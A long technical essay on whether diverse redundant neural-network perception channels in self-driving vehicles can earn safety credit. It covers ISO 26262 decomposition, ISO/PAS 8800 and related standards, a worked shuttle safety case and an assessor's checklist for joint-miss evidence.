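QM ("quality management") means that ordinary quality control is enough. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so a requirement lowered from D to B becomes ASIL B(D).

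If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in each pair add up to the original level. Adding levels would be the same as multiplying failure probabilities if each level meant ten times fewer failures. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, ties its levels to powers of ten. But for software, an ASIL only prescribes methods, so two ASIL B ratings don't provide failure probabilities to multiply.

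*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that developers can use the lower levels only if they assign the two requirements to "sufficiently independent" elements. Otherwise, both requirements keep the original level. A pair that shares a fifth of its failures therefore gets either the full reduction or none, depending on whether the assessor considers it sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software do not normally qualify. Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

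Engineers check independence with a *dependent failure analysis*. According to *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, by the safety consultancy exida, this analysis is meant to find out whether a single event or cause can violate a safety goal through elements that should be independent. It covers common causes and *cascading failures*, in which a fault in one element makes another fail.

ISO 26262 defines failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together differs from the product of their separate probabilities. Knight and Leveson used the same definition to test whether their 27 programs failed independently. But in practice, engineers usually list shared parts and conditions and judge each one. The standard sets no value of ρ or β at which independence is sufficient.

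ISO 26262 also recommends redundancy directly. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces a table of software error-handling methods from the standard's first edition. In it, "independent parallel redundancy" has the highest rating for ASIL D, a lower one for ASIL C, and no recommendation for or against it for ASIL A and B. A developer who follows this advice still has to show that the parallel parts are independent.

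### One decomposition for two learned channels

Suppose a car drives itself in traffic jams while the driver reads, and the hazard analysis assigns ASIL D to braking for a pedestrian in the car's path. The car has a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel. Each has its own neural network, and either can trigger the brakes. The developer would proceed as follows:

1. Write the requirement once for each channel. Each channel alone must detect the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop.
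2. Choose the pair B and B, which makes each requirement ASIL B(D).
3. Assign the requirements to hardware and software. Parts that both channels need, such as the brake controller, stay at ASIL D.
4. Analyse dependent failures between the channels, and remove or control the common causes.
5. Develop each channel with ASIL B methods, then integrate and test the pair with ASIL D methods.

A vote like BMW's fits this procedure less well because no single channel can brake the car, so none fulfils the original requirement alone.

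#### A requirement that no network can meet

The procedure's first step is a problem because, as Werling and colleagues observe, ISO 26262 calls for developers to resolve every error they find. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. Intensive testing of any current perception system will always find violations. Moving the channel from ASIL D to ASIL B relaxes the development methods, but a missed pedestrian is still unacceptable.

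ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), which contains the decomposition rule, excludes the "nominal performance" of systems from its scope. If a developer argues that such a miss is not a malfunction because the network is working as well as it can, decomposition therefore gives no credit for the second channel catching some of the first one's misses. If the miss does count as a malfunction, neither channel can meet its requirement.

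#### Methods written for code

ASIL B methods are also hard to apply to a network. Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can check each step against a complete specification, but a training set is necessarily incomplete. They counted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them for individual units of software. Some work for networks without change, some need adapting, and others, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, apply only to program code.

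They doubted that more or better training data alone could make the error rate low enough at high ASILs. They recommended that the standard require fault tolerance, for example by using redundant pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets and treating disagreement between them as a sign of possible failure. As in the voting schemes described earlier, comparing the detectors reveals only errors that they do not share.

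#### Sufficient independence

A dependent failure analysis can find a shared power supply, and the developer can add a second one. It is much less suited to finding scenes that are hard for both networks. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested used different sensors, yet their misses had a correlation of 0.40. An analysis limited to shared parts would have missed most of the causes of that correlation.

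If the assessor does not accept the channels as sufficiently independent, both requirements return to ASIL D, the highest level, and the developer has to meet it for both networks. The second channel may still prevent many collisions, but it does not make either network easier to approve.

#### Three networks instead of two

ISO 26262 treats combinations of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because they are so unlikely. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) suggested extending this rule to three or more redundant learned components that use different kinds of input, or different models and training data from different teams.

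The extension is hard to justify because the rule covers faults that occur independently. If a pedestrian's dark clothing causes all three networks to fail, those failures are not independent. Morikawa and Matsubara require the components to work independently but offer no test for this. They also found no way other than decomposition to lower a learned component's ASIL, and concluded that each component might still need safety measures for its original ASIL.

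#### Putting the whole requirement on a monitor

Splitting an ASIL D requirement into D and QM avoids most of these difficulties. The developer assigns the entire ASIL D requirement to a conventional monitor and treats the network as ordinary software. Morikawa and Matsubara list this split among their concepts. It too requires sufficient independence between the network and the monitor.

It works well where a simple rule can prevent the harm. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system could steer out of the lane too forcefully for the driver to correct. A steering-force limiter developed to ASIL D prevents this and needs no perception. The driver can correct the weaker steering errors that remain.

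When the driver is reading, nobody can handle the remaining errors. A monitor that checks pedestrian detection also has to detect pedestrians, so it needs either machine learning or a crude rule such as braking for any solid object. For the same reason, it is hard to find a possibly perfect second channel for a car.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a type of document that precedes a full international standard. It extends two older standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for cases in which a working AI system does not perform well enough. It applies whether AI provides a function or acts as a safety mechanism for one, so it also covers a second network that checks the first.

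The introduction states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable residual risk are not possible because uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too fast. The document instead focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technologies and of *architectural and development measures*. Architectural measures include redundant channels, while development measures include better training data. The British standards body BSI has published a worked example by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, which sets out the clause's requirements. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, developers must:

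- justify that the chosen AI technologies can fulfil the safety requirements
- define sufficient measures, in the architecture, the development process or both, for the AI components to meet their requirements
- define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the errors that AI components contribute
- support the effectiveness of the chosen combination of measures with an argument
- analyse the safety of the AI system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of its architectural elements
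- identify differences between the development computers and the car's own hardware, and assess their effects.

The fourth item matters most for diverse redundancy. Developers may use a second channel or other measures, but if they rely on a second channel, they must argue that it is effective. Pointing to different architectures would be a weak argument, since networks with different architectures made nearly the same errors in the experiments described earlier. A count of the hazards that both channels miss would be much better evidence, although the published requirement does not specify a kind of evidence.

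The last item also affects the overlap between channels. Developers often compress a network to fit the car's processor, and compression can change which pedestrians it misses. They should therefore measure shared misses on the compressed networks that will run in the car.

### What clause 10.5 and Annex G add

ISO sells the full text, and its free preview contains only the contents list and introduction. According to the contents list, clause 10.5 gives examples of architectural and development measures in about four pages, and Annex G covers the same subject in fifteen pages. In an ISO draft from August 2024, the annex has a section of about three pages called "Measures for architectural redundancy".

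Annex G is *informative*, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. A developer can take design ideas from its examples, but cannot claim compliance by copying one. The preview does not show whether clause 10.5 or the annex discusses ensembles, or whether either allows a lower failure estimate for diverse channels. A fixed numerical reduction seems unlikely, because the introduction states that detailed requirements are not possible, but confirming this would require the paid text.

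The draft's headings also include *transfer learning*, in which a developer starts from a network that someone has already trained, and *knowledge distillation*, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Both are sensible for a single network, but two channels that start from the same weights or imitate the same larger network can acquire the same weaknesses. Hawkins's example uses transfer learning, starting from a network built for an autonomous truck.

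Other parts of the document bear on redundancy less directly:

- *Clause 8.6* is about the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. It is only about a page long, which leaves little room for a method of calculating joint failure rates.
- *Clause 13* covers safety analysis and has a section on analysis based on test results. A developer could report the shared misses there, along with their causes.
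- *Annex B* gives an example of an assurance argument. In the draft it includes "assurance claim points", where the developer justifies confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. Independence between channels would be an obvious assumption to treat this way.

### Targets for each channel and for the pair

In Hawkins's example, a developer turns a vehicle-level limit into a target for a network that detects stop signs from a camera. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The developer derives the network's target from this limit, the camera's frame rate, the braking distance and the number of frames the car needs to decide. The network must detect a sign, in the correct place, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

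A percentage of frames is a poor substitute for a limit on missed signs. If all signs are visible for the same number of frames, a network can reach 95% by detecting 95 of 100 signs in every frame and never detecting the other 5. If a second network misses the same 5 signs, both channels meet the requirement and the car still misses those signs.

The example later combines the network's requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Nagao and Machida's results show why this would not be enough for a pair of detectors, because each detector's score does not measure whether both miss the same objects.

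Hawkins describes a vehicle with several parallel information channels, but assesses only one camera model and does not quantify the others' contribution. A developer with two channels would need an additional target for joint misses. If each channel may miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the whole system one in 100,000, both channels can meet their own targets whether they miss all the same pedestrians or none of the same ones. With each channel at its limit, the system meets its target only if the second channel misses at most one in 100 of the pedestrians the first one misses.

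The data requirements in the example would not separate the channels either. They concern relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and two networks could satisfy all of them while sharing one data set and any labelling mistakes in it. For diverse channels, a developer could also require that different people collect and label the images for each network.

### BMW's criticism

Werling and colleagues used ISO/PAS 8800 to guide the development of BMW's machine-learning components, but they see a gap in it. Before it can be applied, somebody must divide the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for each AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for that step, but Werling and colleagues argue that neither shows how to do it for cars that drive without the driver's attention.

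ISO 26262 makes no provision for a perception component that is known to fail occasionally. ISO 21448 suggests dividing a vehicle-level risk target into component targets for cars that use one, but by one account it "stays vague" on the method. It mentions techniques such as stochastic simulation without explaining how to use them.

The gap is less serious for driver assistance. The driver can correct many errors, so the permitted failure rate is high enough to verify by road testing. One lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and a test fleet can demonstrate that rate directly.

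The criticism applies especially to redundant channels, because the target for each one depends on how far their failures overlap. For a system target of one failure in 100 million demands, a correlation of 0.01 makes each channel's limit a hundred times stricter than if their failures were independent, as calculated earlier. Setting the right target for a component therefore requires knowing something about the other channel, so a process that starts with component targets already set has made an assumption about independence.

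Hawkins's example illustrates the problem. It refers to a vehicle-level analysis that determines how many missed stop signs are permissible, but gives neither that number nor the calculation that leads from it to 95% of frames.

BMW's alternative is the simulation of whole-vehicle risk described earlier, which makes the assumption about independence visible but does not remove it.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469

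According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts "architectural redundancy patterns" from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems of all kinds. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted that report unchanged as a national standard, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The Indian standard's text is the best public indication of the ideas behind the sections on redundancy in ISO/PAS 8800.

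The report describes three architectures: a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem, a supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits, and redundant learned components with a voter. According to a note, one of them is sufficient, so a developer need not use redundant networks. If the monitor itself uses AI, the developer has to consider how independent it is of the main system.

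The report recommends making redundant networks diverse, and lists different teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors and AI technologies as ways to do so. The list covers most of the changes that might make networks fail differently, but the report does not rank them or estimate their benefit. They are not interchangeable, because separate labelling rules and different sensors address causes of shared errors that a new architecture does not.

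The report is too optimistic about N-version models. It states that separate training makes two models unlikely to be wrong about the same input, but the strongly correlated errors in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments show that separate training alone does not have that effect.

It also raises the question of whether diversity metrics are suitable for choosing ensemble members, but does not answer it. Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments suggest that most are unsuitable and that the rate of shared errors is more useful.

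According to the report, developers who rely on redundancy in a safety argument should show by simulation that the redundant networks have no common cause failures. Simulation can only support an upper limit on the joint failure rate, so it cannot show that such failures never occur. The limit also applies only to encounters like those simulated. For example, if a simulator hides a common cause by rendering dark clothing too brightly, running more encounters would not reveal it.

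The report's section on redundancy gives no formula for combining failure rates and no rule that lowers a safety level for diverse networks. Elsewhere, the report recommends estimating a statistical limit on an AI system's error rate from test data that resemble real use. A developer could do this for a pair of networks by counting the cases that both miss, but that would not reduce the testing needed.

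ISO and IEC have begun work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, it is meant to contain requirements that a developer can comply with.

### Other standards

*ISO 21448*, last published in 2022, covers missed detections and other shortcomings that occur without a system fault, so it suits diverse perception better than ISO 26262 does. Developers can divide a validation target among independent channels, but this usually suits only parts of a system.

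*ISO/TS 5083*, which ISO published in 2025 to replace an earlier technical report, covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, according to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800. A developer who uses redundant networks should therefore expect to need the same argument that they are effective.

*UL 4600* is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, with a third edition from 2023. It requires the developer to present a safety case and support any claim that rests on redundancy, including the claim that the redundant parts do not fail together. It does not prescribe an architecture or a number of channels, so developers may use diverse networks, but doing so brings no standard reduction in other requirements.

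Aviation has the longest experience with dissimilar software. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, treats several dissimilar versions as additional protection once the software has met its normal verification objectives, because engineers usually cannot measure how dissimilar the versions are or how much protection they provide. Airbus likewise uses diverse software without making certification depend on it.

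Aviation has a rule that resembles ASIL decomposition. Under the ARP4754 guidelines for aircraft systems, if a catastrophe can happen only when two independent functions both fail, developers can build both to level B, or one to level A (the most rigorous) and the other to level C or higher. ISO 26262 is more lenient about the second element, which can have no safety level (QM) if the first is built to ASIL D. Both rules cover how rigorously software is developed, and neither gives a probability that two pieces of software fail together.

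### Revisions under way in December 2026

The 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 is still current, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, after abandoning two earlier proposals. ISO plans to replace it with a series of full international standards. In October 2026 it registered the first two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (definitions and concepts) and *Part 2* (general requirements).

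Both projects are at the earliest stage of formal work. Part 2 will set requirements for AI of any kind and leave the details of particular methods, such as machine learning, to later parts. Specific rules for redundant networks would fit better in those later parts, so developers will probably have to work without them for several years.

Two supporting reports have also been in preparation since June 2026. The German standards body DIN lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The first could include a worked example with two channels, and the second could recommend a measure of joint misses. Hawkins's single-camera example provides neither.

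ISO 26262 is also under revision. The 2018 edition of Part 9 remains in force, and the comment period for a working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* ended in March 2026. The draft still covers decomposition and dependent failures, and still excludes nominal performance. If that scope is kept, the next edition will not resolve whether two networks can qualify for a lower ASIL because each detects what the other misses.

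## Writing the safety argument and judging one

Whichever standard applies, a developer who relies on diverse networks must argue that they are effective. Suppose ten small shuttles carry passengers around a business park at up to 20 kilometres per hour. Each has a camera channel and a lidar channel with separately trained networks, and either channel can trigger the brakes. At first, an attendant with a brake button rides on every shuttle. An *encounter* is any occasion when a shuttle has to stop for a pedestrian in its path. The fleet has about 1,000 encounters a day.

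### A claim structure for the shuttle

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for a British defence laboratory. In these templates, each step from lower claims to a higher one needs a *side claim*, which explains why the lower claims are enough. The templates also record reasons for doubt, called *defeaters*. A defeater can be a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recording of both channels repeatedly missing pedestrians, or a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it, such as the discovery that all the tests took place in summer.

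*The missing link* (2021), a template for perception systems, states claims as upper limits on probabilities, so that an assessor can calculate the limit on a higher claim from those below it. In that form, the shuttle's case could be:

- **Top claim:** within its stated conditions, the shuttle fails to stop in no more than 100 of a million encounters.
- **Claim 1, channel performance:** each channel alone misses no more than 1,000 pedestrians in a million encounters.
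- **Claim 2, limited coincident failure:** both channels miss the same pedestrian in no more than 50 of a million.
- **Claim 3, sound voter:** a braking request from either channel fails to stop the shuttle in no more than 10 of a million.
- **Claim 4, safe reaction to disagreement:** if only one channel reports a pedestrian, the shuttle stops, and the stop itself does not hurt anyone.
- **Claim 5, valid conditions:** no more than 40 of a million encounters happen outside the conditions that the tests covered.

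The limits in claims 2, 3 and 5 add up to 100. The side claim is that every missed stop has one of these three causes, with every encounter in untested conditions counted as a failure. The limits can be added even if the causes are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

The doubts add up too. If the developer has 95% confidence in each of the three limits, the doubt about the top claim could be as high as 15%.

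#### Channel performance

To support claim 1, each channel needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss, recorded on the shuttle's own computer. The most likely defeater is a test score that does not measure missed stops, such as an average over video frames. The developer can answer it by scoring each encounter on whether the channel detected the pedestrian early enough for the shuttle to stop.

A score from another data set needs more support. One of the templates' examples starts with a network that found 87% of the traffic lights in a test set. Applying this figure to a vehicle requires two more claims: that the lights in the test set resemble those on the road, and that retraining has not made the network worse.

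This case never multiplies the two channels' miss rates. It includes Claim 1 because the shuttle may have to return slowly on one channel, and because a rise in one channel's misses is an early sign of trouble.

#### Limited coincident failure

For claim 2, the developer can count joint misses directly. The fleet has 60,000 encounters in two months, and if none of them is a joint miss, the developer can be 95% confident that the limit holds. Keeping the doubt about the whole case to 5% would take about 82,000 encounters without a joint miss.

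The most serious doubt is that joint misses go unrecorded, because neither channel reports a person both have missed. The developer therefore needs a separate record of who was in the path, for example from fixed cameras beside the route and the attendants' use of the brake button.

The limit is also ambitious. To meet it when the camera misses 1,000 pedestrians in a million, the lidar must miss no more than 5% of those 1,000. In the road data of Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector missed 28% of the nearby objects that the camera detector had missed. At that rate, the camera could miss no more than about 180 pedestrians in a million.

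A list of each channel's weaknesses can help explain the overlap, but weaknesses with different names can still be connected. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) gives an invented example in which occlusion and object size affect one sensor, while traffic density and distance affect the other. The two lists share no items, but dense traffic also causes occlusion by hiding people.

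#### The voter and its reaction to disagreement

Claim 3 is the easiest to support with conventional methods, since the logic only has to pass on a request from either channel. The evidence would be code verification, brake tests and fault injection. The most likely defeater is a frozen channel that looks the same as a channel with no request to send. Tests that cut cables and delay messages can show that the shuttle stops when messages from a channel stop arriving.

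For claim 4, the main doubt is false stops, which can throw standing passengers to the floor. A short test is weak evidence that false stops are rare. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in simulation and had no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or one run in 28. To claim no more than one false stop in 1,000 trips, the shuttle's operator needs about 3,000 trips without one, plus braking tests with people standing.

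#### Valid conditions

The evidence for claim 5 is a log of light, weather and crowding on the route, compared with a log of the same conditions during the tests. The most likely defeater is a change in conditions after the tests, such as the first snow. To answer it, the shuttle has to detect when conditions are outside its limits, for example with a visibility sensor, and stop.

The allowance of 40 in a million is about 15 encounters a year. If the fleet runs for twelve hours a day, ten minutes of fog that testing did not cover could use up the whole year's allowance.

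### Why diversity alone gives weak assurance

The top claim allows one missed stop every ten days across the fleet, which is tolerable only with an attendant on board. Suppose the operator wants to remove the attendants and aims for one missed stop in 10 million encounters. Showing this rate by counting failures would take 30 million encounters without one, or 82 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe assurance as weak, modest or strong when it supports failure rates of around 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. They have little doubt that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but they object that nobody can tell how much reliability a particular system gains from diversity, because validating independence is infeasible. Hard cases also do not become rarer as a developer collects more of them.

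They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included this scene, and two networks trained without similar examples may both misjudge it.

They therefore give diversity a smaller role, modelled on the "ladder" of systems in a nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if it exceeds safety limits. The first two differ in function and construction, but only the shutdown system has to meet the safety target. The limitation system is useful because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

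### Seven architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to vehicles. In their scheme, a perception system builds a model of the surroundings and an action system uses it to plan movements. A conventional *action check* can veto a dangerous plan, but it relies on the same model. A *backup*, conventional software with its own conventional sensing, can override everything else.

| | Design | Judgement |
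|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI perception and action, with no guard | Unassured |
| 2 | Design 1 with a backup | Assured |
| 3 | Design 1 with an action check | Not assurable |
| 4 | Design 3 with a backup | Assured |
| 5 | Design 3 with a second, different AI perception system for the check | Not assurable |
| 6 | Two different AI perception systems that build one model, with an action check | Weakly assured |
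| 7 | Design 6 with a backup | Assured |

Adding a backup turns design 1 into 2, design 3 into 4 and design 6 into 7. The backup makes the networks' failures matter less but doesn't improve the networks themselves. If the perception system misses a pedestrian in design 3, the action check approves a path through her, whereas in design 4 the backup can still stop the vehicle.

With the backup in design 7, the two perception systems only have to be right often enough that the backup seldom acts, whereas in design 6 the vehicle's safety depends on them rarely being wrong together. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car whose main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A backup would brake hard at the last moment, but a second perception system that reports an unknown obstruction could make the car change lanes in good time.

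The shuttle is closest to design 5 because its channels do not share a model. Bloomfield and Rushby rate this design below design 6 because nothing compares the two models. That ranking is less convincing for a vehicle that only has to stop. If either channel can brake, the shuttle doesn't need a common model, and the developer can count joint misses equally well in either design.

They also sketch an eighth design with several backups, each built for a narrow set of conditions, and an assured detector that selects the right one. This kind of selection sometimes failed in an experiment with a radio-controlled car, described in the York guidance by Bloomfield and colleagues. One network decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner and passed the image to a network specialised in that part of the track. Offline results improved significantly, but the first network sent some images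 to the wrong specialised network. A safety case for the eighth design would need a separate claim about its detector.

### What an assured backup covers

A backup for the shuttle could resemble the one that *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tests in simulation. It groups lidar points into objects without machine learning. Geometry guarantees that it detects any object at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The minimum height for guaranteed detection increases with distance, and this determines the highest speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time.

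The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the shuttle's path. Bansal and colleagues call crossing traffic an open problem.

A rough calculation shows why this is hard. At 20 kilometres per hour, with half a second to react and braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle needs about 8 metres and 2.4 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 3 metres in that time. The backup would have to react to people within 3 metres of either side of the shuttle's path, so the shuttle would keep stopping for people on the pavement.

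An earlier version of the backup braked needlessly because it treated every obstacle in view as if it were in the vehicle's lane. To reduce this, Bansal and colleagues let the backup use lane markings detected by the driving network. They prove that this preserves the guarantee if no data path connects lane detection with the obstacle detector that the backup guards. The backup may not use the output of any stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault there could cause both the detector and the backup to fail.

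The proof covers how data flows between the two functions, but not how likely they are to fail together. Heavy rain could hide both the lane markings and the pedestrian even if no data passes between the functions. Bansal and colleagues exclude such double failures from the guarantee and show that they are at least as dangerous as they would be with a backup that ignores lane markings.

The backup's coverage can also limit the result. Suppose the shuttle's two channels meet their top claim of 100 missed stops in a million in every kind of encounter. To reduce that to one in 10 million, a backup would have to cover at least 99.9% of encounters, even if it never failed.

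### The case for granting more credit

If a usable backup is so hard to build, there is a case for relying more on the networks. Supporters can cite sensors that work on different physical principles, measured overlap in failures, monitoring in service and the lack of a better alternative.

Using sensors that work on different physical principles answers part of the objection, because a dark road is hard for a camera and easy for a lidar. However, Werling and colleagues conclude that different sensor principles can minimise common factors but not eliminate them. Different sensors also help little with a scene that neither network has learned to interpret, such as the one in San Francisco.

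**Measured overlap** is convincing up to the level somebody has measured, which for the shuttle is 50 joint misses in a million. The argument becomes a problem when a developer measures something easier and infers the overlap from it.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, estimate the rate of dangerous failures in obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. They combine conventional image processing with a neural network, and the voter reports an obstacle if either channel finds one. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's result. A chi-square test for statistical dependence then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If the test shows no dependence, they treat the channels' missed obstacles as independent and multiply the miss rates. If each channel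 misses 4% of obstacles, a pair misses 0.16%. With one obstacle or degraded image every 12 hours, three such pairs give 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, far below their limit of 10⁻⁷.

The inference does not hold, because two channels can rely on unrelated pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothing. A test may also find no dependence because it used too few images to reveal it. The calculation leaves almost no room for error, since the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour corresponds to about 1.2 missed obstacles in a million. If all six camera channels missed the same two obstacles in a million, the system would exceed the limit, however well each channel performed on the rest.

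**Monitoring in service** adds evidence every day. Whenever one channel detects a pedestrian that the other missed, the shuttle records a miss without anyone labelling an image. Developers can also track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that give warning before an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is how often a car comes within a metre of a pedestrian.

Monitoring is weakest for joint misses. Yang and Wang's monitor detected 29 of 31 failures in difficult simulated scenes. In one scene, it raised an alarm when sun glare made a tracked pedestrian disappear from the network's output. In the two failures the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule to catch such errors, but its formula compares the label with the object's true identity, which isn't available to a vehicle on the road.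 A second channel could help, but only if it did not make the same mistake.

**The lack of a better alternative** is a good reason to use diversity, but it is not evidence of how often the channels fail together. It may also be a reason to reconsider the target failure probability. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. They cite a study that found human drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

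A developer can demonstrate a 1% joint miss rate with about 300 encounters without a joint miss, without assuming independence. The freight-train target is more than 8,000 times stricter. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is therefore decisive for the freight-train target but almost irrelevant to the 1% target. An assessor can reasonably give credit for diversity only down to the joint failure rate that the developer has demonstrated by counting.

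### Three strengths of claim

A developer can make three claims about the shuttle's diverse channels:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Independence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity reduces risk | Both channels' results on the same encounters, with false stops included | No |
| Diversity reduces demands on an assured backup | A count of how often the backup has to act, and a separate case for the backup | No |
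| Diversity supports a stated failure rate | A count of joint misses down to that rate, or a justified limit on the overlap | Only if the developer multiplies |

The easiest claim to support is that adding a second channel reduces risk. If the lidar misses 20 pedestrians in 30,000 encounters and the camera detects 15 of those 20, the camera clearly helps detect pedestrians. The developer still has to check that the camera's extra false stops do not cause more harm than the added detections prevent. This claim can justify paying for a second channel, but it cannot show that the shuttle is safe enough.

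**Reducing demands** on the backup fits the role that Bloomfield and Rushby give diversity. With one channel at its limit of 1,000 misses in a million, the fleet's backup would act about once a day. With both channels at their joint limit of 50 in a million, it would act once every 20 days. The operator can check these rates within months.

If this claim is wrong but the backup works every time, the main result is more emergency stops. If the backup sometimes fails, there will also be more accidents, because the system relies on it more often. The pedestrians that both channels miss are probably harder to detect than average, so the developer cannot assume that the backup's failure rate in ordinary tests applies to them.

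**Supporting a stated failure rate** takes the most evidence. The shuttle's developer can support a rate of one in 10,000 by counting failures, but needs an argument about how the channels' failures overlap to support one in 10 million. A small doubt about that argument has a large effect. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* starts from an assessor's confidence that two channels are "not worse than independence" and updates the result after demands without a failure.

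A simple calculation shows how much the remaining doubt matters. Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% confident that the pair does no worse than independent channels would. If the assessor is wrong, the pair may be no better than one channel. The cautious estimate is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴,

which is about 100 times the figure for independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

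### An assessor's checklist

These faults are easy to overlook because each one leaves a case that seems complete:

| Fault | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The developer infers independence from separate teams, suppliers or architectures | A count of the hazards that both channels missed |
| The overlap comes only from easy data, such as clear days | Joint misses for each condition, with how often that condition occurs on the route |
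| The developer discarded disagreements as noise or labelling errors | The full log, with a reason for every exclusion |
| The developer retrained one channel and never compared the pair again | A new count of joint misses for the versions now in use |
| Joint misses come only from the channels' own logs | A separate record of who was in the path |
| A test found no dependence, and the case treats this as proof of independence | An upper limit on joint misses and the number of hazards behind it |
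| The case counts sensors instead of the conditions they cover | A list of the zones around the vehicle and the conditions in which each channel works |
| The backup uses data from a stage that also feeds the network it guards | A diagram of every data path into the backup |
| The case quotes a guarantee without its assumptions, such as stationary obstacles | The share of real encounters that meet those assumptions |
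| A short test without false alarms supports a claim that they are rare | An upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
| Each lower claim has 95% confidence, and so does the top claim | A calculation that adds up the doubts |

The row on counting sensors follows *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), which points out that a vehicle's perception can work overall and still be insufficient in one area around the vehicle. For example, a shuttle may have four forward-facing sensors but only one covering the side where passengers get off.
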